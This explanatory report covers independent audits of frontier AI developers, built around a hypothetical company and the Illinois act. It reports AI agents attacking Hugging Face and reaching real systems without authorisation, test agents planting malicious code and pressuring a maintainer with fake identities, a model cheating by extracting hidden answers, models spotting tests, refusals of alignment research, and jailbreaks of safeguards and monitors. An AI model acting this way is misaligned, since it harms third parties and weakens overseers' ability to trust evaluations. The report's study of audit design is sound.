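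| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Larkfield's false statement about outside experts shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might read the experts' report and accept Larkfield's word that they had tested the released model. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for the test logs and might notice the wrong version number. If Larkfield had altered the logs, the auditor would probably need the monitoring records available at AAL-3. If Larkfield had also tampered with the monitoring, only an AAL-4 audit would be likely to reveal it.

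The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that in the previous year built a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. AAL-4 would suit agreements between countries that don't trust each other, such as one between the United States and China on AI safety.

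In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. A legislature that required AAL-4 now would be requiring methods that researchers are still developing.

AAL-1 is a low minimum. The paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call such a short check an audit. An AAL-1 audit also provides little information about the rest of the company, so it would be a poor fit for the Illinois requirement to assess internal controls in detail. The tasks in AAL-2, such as reading decision records and interviewing staff in several departments, match that requirement much better.

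### How platform auditors dealt with vague duties

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The law demands reasonable assurance from these audits, even about duties that nobody has agreed how to measure. Some duties are specific, such as naming a contact for the authorities. Others are very broad, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to public health or civic debate.

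The first 19 services published their audit reports in late 2024. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), only the report on Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, contained no negative conclusion. In 17 of the 19 audits, auditors used ISAE 3000, the accountants' international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in presenting the system as working.

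| Conclusions on individual obligations | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Yet more than four-fifths of the overall opinions were negative in both years, because one failed obligation can make the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 80 obligations and an independent 2% chance of failing each, it would fail at least one about 80% of the time. The Illinois test of substantial compliance avoids this problem, but the auditor must then decide how many failures are too many.

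Auditors often dealt with undefined terms by using the platform's own definition. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that EY copied the legal text into its Facebook report as the audit criteria and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. For example, Facebook defined "timely" complaint handling as handling complaints within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

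The European Commission told auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that a platform uses to monitor its own compliance with the Digital Services Act. Under its rules, an auditor who finds that the platform met its benchmark but doubts the benchmark should give a "positive with comments" conclusion. Holznagel argues that auditors should use only those of the platform's measurements that are compatible with the act, because they must assess compliance with the law and not with the company's reading of it. His interpretation better suits an independent audit, but the Commission's wording made it easy for cautious auditors to avoid judging whether a platform's benchmark was adequate.

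The platform's definition could remove the difficult part of a duty. The act bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the public reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. For Meta, reasonable certainty meant the age the user had stated, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure.

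Auditors also used different tests for the duty to let users change how a platform selects content for them. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, while Meta's checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. TikTok's auditors reported that they lacked evidence about all the changes made during the year, and reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues point out that the auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave the least favorable result. Their study covers only four reports, and the confidential versions may contain more detail.

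Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-year reports and found that auditors mainly checked procedures for systemic risks, looking at whether platforms had documented their assessments and linked each risk to a measure for reducing it. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative conclusions on its systemic-risk duties. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations and advertising affected the risks. FTI also used specific readability tests to decide whether X's terms were clear, which shows that an auditor can choose a measure when the law doesn't supply one.

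Auditors of four platforms disclaimed an opinion on the main risk duties, meaning that they declined to say whether the platforms complied. The Commission was already investigating those platforms, and an industry group of audit firms had advised that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Holznagel found no legal basis for omitting these opinions. He also criticised EY for stating that it gave no opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. A similar statement in an audit of Larkfield would exclude much of what the public wants to know.

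Auditors found more failures where a duty was specific. For example, platforms must promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check this by reading a sample of messages, and in the second year, 43% of the audit reports had a negative conclusion on this duty. Auditors found few failures on systemic risk, probably at least as much because there was no clear test as because the platforms performed well.

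Illinois still has a year to clarify its vague terms. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. In it, the agency could ask auditors to state their own interpretation of each unclear term beside the developer's. For example, a developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. If Larkfield took that to mean use by more than 1,000 employees and its auditor thought 50 was enough, the report would show the disagreement instead of just recording a pass.

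## What auditors need to see

Since Larkfield holds nearly all the evidence, anyone who requires an audit must decide what the auditor may see and what they may take away. An auditor who can only type questions into the chat page can't find out whether someone changed the date on a test result.

### From the chat page to the staff

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the first full case that auditors need to do more than question a model. With black-box access, an auditor sends requests and reads the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and can also train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word. The paper adds a separate category,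 outside-the-box access, for information about how the company built and uses the model.

The table applies these ideas to Larkfield. The order is only a rough guide, since a company might hand over its meeting minutes but not its weights.

| What the auditor can use | A question that the access in the rows above cannot answer |
|---|---|
| The public product | Can a stranger with a paid account get working attack code? (This is the starting point.) |
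| The model with safeguards removed | How many of the 100 software flaws can the model exploit if its filters fail? |
| The model's internals | Could a thief retrain the model to do things it now appears unable to do? |
| Training records | Did Larkfield train the model on the test questions? |
| Logs | What has the model done for Larkfield's engineers since March? |
| Documents | What limit did the safety framework set on the day of the release, and who approved the release? |
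| Staff | Why did managers approve the release two days before they got the test results? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence, argues that black-box access, which lets an auditor query a system and see its answers, should be the minimum for any audit. It explains that the answers are concrete evidence about the system and that an auditor can easily repeat the queries whatever the model's design. Black-box access also carries fewer risks for the company than opening up the model would.

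But nobody can try every possible request. Suppose Larkfield's model gives dangerous help for one request in a million. An auditor who sent 10,000 typical requests would have about a 1% chance of seeing this, while customers who sent 50 million requests a day would see it about 50 times each day. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

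An auditor who uses only the public product can't tell the model apart from its filters either. They would record Larkfield's score of four exploited flaws but not its score of 37 without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, to find out how bad the worst case could be.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and keep making the changes that raise it, rather than guess which requests will cause trouble. Fine-tuning can also reveal hidden abilities. If Larkfield's model explained how to grow a dangerous virus after training on a few hundred examples unrelated to biology, the knowledge must already have been in the model.

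Developers have argued against this kind of access. Casper and colleagues cite Google's claim, made while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. This argument is weaker for large language models, because the source code reveals little about what a model has learned and auditors need to work with the weights.

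Auditors can test a model thoroughly without taking a copy of its weights. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, they can run any process on the model through the company's systems but can't copy the weights. According to their comparison, this permits every attack, fine-tuning and interpretability method that full white-box access does. A developer that refuses to hand over a copy therefore needs a separate reason for refusing the tests.

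Even with full access to the finished model, an auditor can't see how Larkfield got its own test results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for frontier developers, explains that an assessor repeating a test may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. A model with a 20% chance of exploiting a particular flaw on each attempt has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so an auditor couldn't check Larkfield's score of 37 without knowing how many attempts it had allowed. Auditors also need more than documents, because reviewing the method can't catch mistakes made while running the test.

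Training records help an auditor interpret a good result. If Larkfield had trained its model to refuse those same 100 requests, an auditor could learn little from the score of four about how the model would handle a new one. Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs as sources on decisions inside the company, and add interviews for matters that staff haven't documented well. Larkfield's minutes might show that managers approved the release on Monday, but an auditor might have to ask the managers whether they had seen a draft of the results on Sunday.

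The access an auditor needs depends on the conclusion they have to reach. For high assurance, Brundage and colleagues call for white-box access to all models, access to the training data, and interviews with all relevant staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of access that correspond to the requirements of the EU's code of practice. The paper counts time as a form of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. An auditor who gets Larkfield's weights only a day before the report is due can't do much with them.

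Some companies already give outsiders extensive access. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, published a report on the risks of AI agents inside companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information.

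### Why developers limit access

A developer has good reasons to be careful about what it shows an auditor. Its training methods may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the auditor may soon work for a competitor. Larkfield's model has 2 trillion parameters, which would take up 2 terabytes at one byte each and fit on a portable drive. The logs may contain patients' notes from the emergency department summariser. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

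A model tested without safeguards can also do harm outside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for evaluation, and a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let the models reach the internet. An auditor who asks for a model without safeguards should therefore have to show that the test environment can contain it.

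A company may also cite trade secrets to hide an embarrassing mistake. An outsider can't easily tell whether a claim of secrecy is genuine, so looking for a safe way to show the auditor the evidence is better than arguing about motives.

| Arrangement | How it could work at Larkfield | Drawback for the auditor | Does the Illinois act allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site reading | The auditor reads the full risk report in Denver | Checking a detail later means another trip | Yes, expressly |
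| Restricted notes and copying | The auditor may write down findings but not training methods | It is harder to support the conclusion later | Yes, expressly |
| Controlled computers | The auditor tests the model on a monitored machine that blocks copying | Larkfield may be able to watch the tests | Probably |
| Staged disclosure | The auditor sees a summary first, then a sample, then the full records | Larkfield could use up the time on early stages | Probably, if the auditor sees everything necessary in time |

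Monitored computers can protect the developer but expose the auditor's tests. If Larkfield's engineers see the test questions, they can train the next version to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried out software for this that uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep each side's data hidden from the other. So far they have tried it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

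Companies planning a merger face a similar problem, because they have to examine a competitor's secrets before they know whether the deal will go ahead. They often use a "clean team", whose members see the confidential material but stay out of decisions where knowing it could create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could likewise let two people examine Larkfield's training methods and bar them from working for Larkfield's competitors for a time. For user data, Larkfield could run the auditor's searches itself and return only counts, though the auditor would need a way to check that Larkfield had run them correctly. Larkfield could also remove patients' names before the auditor reads a sample.

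### What Illinois gives the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly entitled the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. But the developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The act's examples are on-site reading, limits on notes and copying, confidentiality requirements, and bans on keeping or removing materials. The list is open-ended, so it probably also covers controlled computers and staged disclosure.

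The act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. It also refers only to "materials", so Larkfield could argue that the auditor has no right to interview staff or run the model. The auditor could reply that logs and test results are materials, and that nobody can assess the company's internal controls in detail without talking to the people who operate them. The state's guidance could settle this before 2028 by listing interviews and model queries as normal parts of an audit.

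A complete ban on keeping materials would also conflict with auditing standards, which normally require auditors to keep records that support their conclusions. Larkfield and its auditor could solve this by storing the working papers in a sealed archive on Larkfield's premises and allowing the auditor to reopen it if someone challenged the report.

Under the act, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so Larkfield can let an auditor test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

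Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need may qualify their opinion or decline to give one. In Illinois, the audit report should likewise list anything important that the developer refused to provide. Otherwise, readers may assume that the auditor saw it and found nothing wrong.

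### Auditors as targets

An auditor with access to several developers' models is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier that year and believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either.

METR sorts its data into four classes by sensitivity. The least sensitive class is what it has already published, and the second is unpublished results and access keys for public models. The third covers private models, hidden reasoning and models without their usual safeguards. The most sensitive class includes developers' training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

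In March 2026, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login page, and an attacker who found the site asked an agent for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in computing credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. Staff didn't notice at first because they were used to heavy usage and error messages, and the key had no spending limit. But the researcher had no access to the two most sensitive classes, so the stolen key worked only for public models.

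The incident in May came closer to exposing developers' secrets. While hackers were probing METR's systems, a bug in its public transcript viewer made it possible to reach unpublished data. The viewer's database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but METR had accidentally included some results from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR's records show that the hackers tried the same entry point, but not that they discovered the bug.

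METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. METR is candid about mistakes in its post, but the account is its own. METR let several AI companies read the post before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

These incidents support developers' demands for strict security, but they don't justify refusing access. An auditor who reads Larkfield's training records in Denver and takes no copies can't later leak them through a faulty website. For material that has to leave the building, Larkfield could ask the auditor to show how it separates sensitive data and how quickly it can cancel a stolen key.

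### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist published their findings on 26 August, and their report describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

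METR had recently described the access that a full investigation of such an incident would need. The table compares that description, as The Decoder summarised it, with the access that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the investigators got.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators got |
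|---|---|
| Possibly weeks or months | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents; use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the rest |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity by their estimate |
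| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the training causes were out of scope |

OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six were close to questions METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to fix the problem. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

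The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to analyse the data with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also switched off the model's cyber filters, which had interfered with the analysis, and raised the usage limit tenfold to 400 million tokens a minute. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators had to rely heavily on the model. They acknowledge that it made mistakes, and that they can't rule out that it misled them about an incident it had taken part in.

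The three visits show why an auditor needs to know how a company selected its evidence. During the first, OpenAI provided about 280 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, but most were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

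OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search that they could understand. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. This time they identified the likely author of 99 of 100 sampled messages. If they had stopped after two days, as planned, they would have based their report on a minority of the evidence.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. This helps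 readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether the deletions were serious.

Critics objected most strongly to the scope of the investigation. Platformer noted that it excluded events after 13 July, in which the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI disclosed little about them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company hired other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But readers can't use that work to fill the gaps in the METR and Redwood report unless they know what those advisers saw.

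Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as an excellent precedent. They argue that bringing in outsiders early is valuable, and praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during a busy period. They admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The later visits support their account of OpenAI as cooperative, since the company provided evidence that exposed the weakness of its first selection. Still, investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be tactful, and readers can't tell how much that changed the report.

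A legal right of access would remove some of this pressure. If a similar incident happened at Larkfield after 2028, its Illinois auditor could examine whether the company had followed its own rules for responding to incidents. Larkfield couldn't limit the auditor to seven questions, though it might still try to limit the dates. The act also doesn't expressly require Larkfield to keep the model available for testing.

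## Carrying out an audit step by step

Once Larkfield and its auditor have agreed on what the auditor may see, the auditor has to produce one signed report from thousands of records, a few dozen conversations and some model tests. Suppose the work starts on 6 March 2028 and takes twelve weeks. It covers the year from 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028, during which Larkfield released nine versions of its model. The auditor follows the steps of an ordinary audit, with extra work on the model.

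| Step | Weeks | What the auditor produces | Sign of a poor job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and criteria | 1 | Engagement letter | Larkfield picks the months and versions |
| Map the claims | 1–2 | A list of claims, each with the evidence that could refute it | The list holds only claims that are easy to confirm |
| Rank the risks | 2 | A test plan | Every claim gets the same number of hours |
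| Collect documents | 2–5 | An index of what the auditor requested, received and did not receive | The auditor reads whatever Larkfield sends |
| Interview staff | 3–6 | Notes that each interviewee has checked | Only managers speak, or they sit in on everyone else |
| Test controls | 4–8 | Samples, with every failure recorded | The auditor accepts a written procedure as proof that staff follow it |
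| Run or repeat evaluations | 5–9 | Scores, with the version, settings and number of attempts | A single score without any of these details |
| Weigh contrary evidence | 9–10 | A graded list of findings | Awkward findings disappear without explanation |
| Let the company respond | 10–11 | Larkfield's comments and the auditor's answers | The wording softens and nobody records why |
| Conclude | 12 | Signed report | One verdict covers claims that nobody tested |

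### From the contract to a test plan

The engagement letter is the contract between Larkfield and the auditor. It names the period, all nine versions and any model that Larkfield used only internally. The criteria are Section 10 of the Illinois act, Larkfield's safety framework as it read on each date, and its public statements about risk. The letter also lists what the auditor will not examine, and lets the auditor add tests if something suspicious turns up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom and to choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company picked.

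A short statement of an audit's scope can prevent a lot of misreading. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it named two questions: whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

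The auditor next goes through Larkfield's framework, transparency reports and website, looking for claims that evidence could prove false. "We take security seriously" can't be audited because no evidence could refute it. Suppose the auditor finds 64 claims, and 41 are precise enough to check. The auditor lists the other 23 in the report as too vague, and writes down what would prove each of the 41 wrong. For example, Larkfield claims that two people approve every copy of the weights, so a single copy in the access log with only one approval would disprove that claim.

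Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, doubts that this method suits the largest risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. She is right about questions such as whether a model would resist oversight, for which no settled test exists. But the rule about copying weights is easy to check, and an auditor should not skip it. Larkfield's auditor therefore tests the 41 claims but keeps a fifth of the hours for dangers that Larkfield's claims don't cover.

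The auditor ranks the claims by how much harm a failure could do and how likely Larkfield is to have got the claim wrong. Claims about handling weapons-related requests rank near the top, and the list of supported languages ranks at the bottom. A claim moves up if a single employee runs the relevant control, or if telling the truth would have delayed a launch.

### Documents and interviews

Before requesting documents, the auditor asks for indexes, such as a list of every release meeting in the year, so that the auditor rather than Larkfield chooses which minutes to read. The auditor also requests drafts and internal reviews, because a final version may omit doubts raised in earlier ones. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see which passages were withheld from the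 public.

Interviews are most useful when they lead to another record. Larkfield's minutes show that three managers approved the January 2028 release on a Monday, although the test results are dated Wednesday. The auditor sees the managers separately and asks each one what they knew about the tests when they approved the release, because a leading question such as "You had seen the results by then, hadn't you?" would invite a yes. Two of them remember a draft that arrived on Sunday. The auditor asks for the email and finds that the engineers sent the draft to only one manager, and that it covered 60 of the 100 software flaws. The auditor also talks to the engineers who ran the test, who would know whether anyone had hurried them.

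### Testing controls by sampling

Larkfield promises to review weapons-related requests within a day. To test this, the auditor first follows one flagged request from the filter to the reviewer's decision to learn how the procedure works. The auditor then checks that the review log is complete. The log holds 10,000 requests for the year, but the filter's counter shows 10,400, so 400 requests never reached a reviewer. Sampling the log could not have revealed this, because the missing requests were never in it.

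For the 10,000 that did reach a reviewer, the auditor lets a random number generator pick the records. If a share p of all records breach the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen records include no breach is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants a sample large enough to keep this chance at or below 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If the auditor reads 59 records and finds no late review, they can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of reviews were late. If 5% were late, the chance of finding none would be just under 5% with 59 records (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048) but just over 5% with 58 (0.95^58 ≈ 0.051). Testing for lower breach rates requires much larger samples.

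| Breach rate the auditor wants to rule out | Records needed, with no breach among them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean records. For 299 records, this gives 1%.

The formula treats the pool of records as very large. In a pool of 10,000, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one late review, and the auditor would have to read 9,500 records to have a 95% chance of finding it. It is simpler to have software compare the times on all 10,000.

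"95% confidence" describes how often the method goes wrong. If exactly 5% of Larkfield's reviews were late, about 1 in 20 samples of 59 reviews would still contain no late reviews. An auditor who tested ten separate controls this way, each failing 5% of the time, would have roughly a 40% chance of clearing at least one of them.

If the auditor finds one late review, ruling out a 5% breach rate requires a sample of 93 with no other breach. The auditor should choose between 59 and 93 before looking at any records, because starting with 59 and adding more whenever the sample fails gives the company extra chances to pass.

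### When an attacker picks the cases

The bound holds only if the auditor picks the cases at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets Larkfield's model to give dangerous help. An auditor who tries 299 random phrasings has a 97% chance of seeing no failures, and can then truthfully report a failure rate below 1%. But a criminal needs only one phrasing that works, which they can reuse. A program that tried one random phrasing a second would have a 95% chance of finding one in a little over eight hours. Real attackers do better, because they start with methods that have worked on other models.

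The UK's AI Security Institute has attacked models this way for years. According to Raconteur, it had made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and got past the safeguards of every one. But Computer Weekly reported that, over several generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general.

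An auditor should therefore report how many people attempted an attack, for how long, with what skills and access, and what they achieved, instead of giving a percentage. METR lists two exercises of this kind from 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. If such a team found nothing at Larkfield, the auditor could conclude that attackers of similar skill would probably need more than three weeks, but not that the system was secure.

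### Running and repeating model evaluations

Repeating all of Larkfield's tests would take too long, so the auditor selects some. The Frontier Model Forum explains that assessors usually repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit. Larkfield reports that with safeguards on, its model exploits four of the 100 flaws, which is close enough to the limit of five to check. If the 100 flaws are a random sample of all similar flaws, a score of four is consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 10%. Even if the model kept exploiting 4% of the flaws, the auditor would need to test well over 1,000 to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

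The auditor also asks whether the test measures the right thing. The Forum gives the example of hacking exercises that may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. When assessors repeat a test, they sometimes find that a small change in a prompt's wording, or in the setting that controls how random the answers are, changes the score.

Like Anthropic, the AI Security Institute has run tests that affected the real world. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had restricted the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered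 their design (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Larkfield's auditor should have the same protections in place before the first run.

**The tested version may not be the one people use.** METR began as a team called ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, the team warned at the time that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version. Testers now often get several versions. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), testers switched off the cyber safeguards and ran the models against a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both models broke in. The result describes what the models can do, but the institute warns that it does not describe the product the public uses.

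Larkfield's auditor tests the model with and without safeguards and records exactly which weights, filters and tools were in use. A digital fingerprint of the weights file helps because it changes if anyone alters the file. After the release, the auditor buys ordinary access and repeats a few questions to see whether the public version behaves like the tested one.

**Tests often underestimate ability.** A model may fail because it ran out of time, lacked a tool or refused a task it could have done. It may also cheat. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and tried to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.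 The estimate depends almost entirely on how the testers score attempts that involve cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It also told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

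Counting a cheat as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is, since a model that steals the answer might still have been able to work it out. Larkfield's auditor should close the loophole and run the task again. More generally, the auditor should give the model better tools, more time and more attempts until the score stops rising, and should report the result as a minimum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

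**Models can recognise a test.** A model that behaves well only while it thinks someone is watching can pass every test. The AI Security Institute looked for this behaviour in four models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, while a second model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's commands. Some of the research would have changed the assistant's values or made it easier to monitor, so a model with goals of its own might have had a motive to do the work badly.

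The testers found no sabotage. Software flagged some sessions as suspicious, but people read a selection of them and found only false alarms. However, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused research they considered inappropriate. The unreleased Opus version mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. For Sonnet, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

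A model that rarely mentions being tested may still notice tests. Apollo Research, another group that tests models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and not mention it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment a good deal, which makes the first explanation less likely.

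The institute tried to solve this by making its tests look like real work. Its staff copied the tools and message patterns of a commercial coding assistant, then asked models to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. On everyday tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, probably because the tasks were unusual. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Larkfield's auditor therefore compares the test sessions with logs of the model's ordinary work for Larkfield's engineers, to see whether it cut corners in one and not the other, which the test alone could not reveal.

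**Results go out of date.** Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it lapse automatically when one of its assumptions fails. Even a fast review can take months to reach the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, which is enough time for Larkfield to release two or three versions.

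Larkfield's auditor attaches a condition to each finding. The score of four applies to the version released in January 2028 until Larkfield changes the weights, loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Larkfield runs a short set of automated tests on every new version, and the auditor returns if the score changes a lot. The findings about who approves releases stay valid longer, since Larkfield changes its procedures less often than its model. A tester with only voluntary access has no guarantee of returning. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might stop giving the AI Security Institute new models to test.

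### From findings to a signed report

In the ninth week, a former reviewer tells the auditor that on busy nights staff closed overdue cases in batches without reading them. The auditor goes back to the log and finds 600 cases closed in groups of 20 or more within the same minute. Four were in the sample of 59, and the auditor had counted all four as reviewed on time. The log entries were genuine, but they showed only that someone had closed the cases. A poor auditor would note that the sample had passed and leave the tip out of the report.

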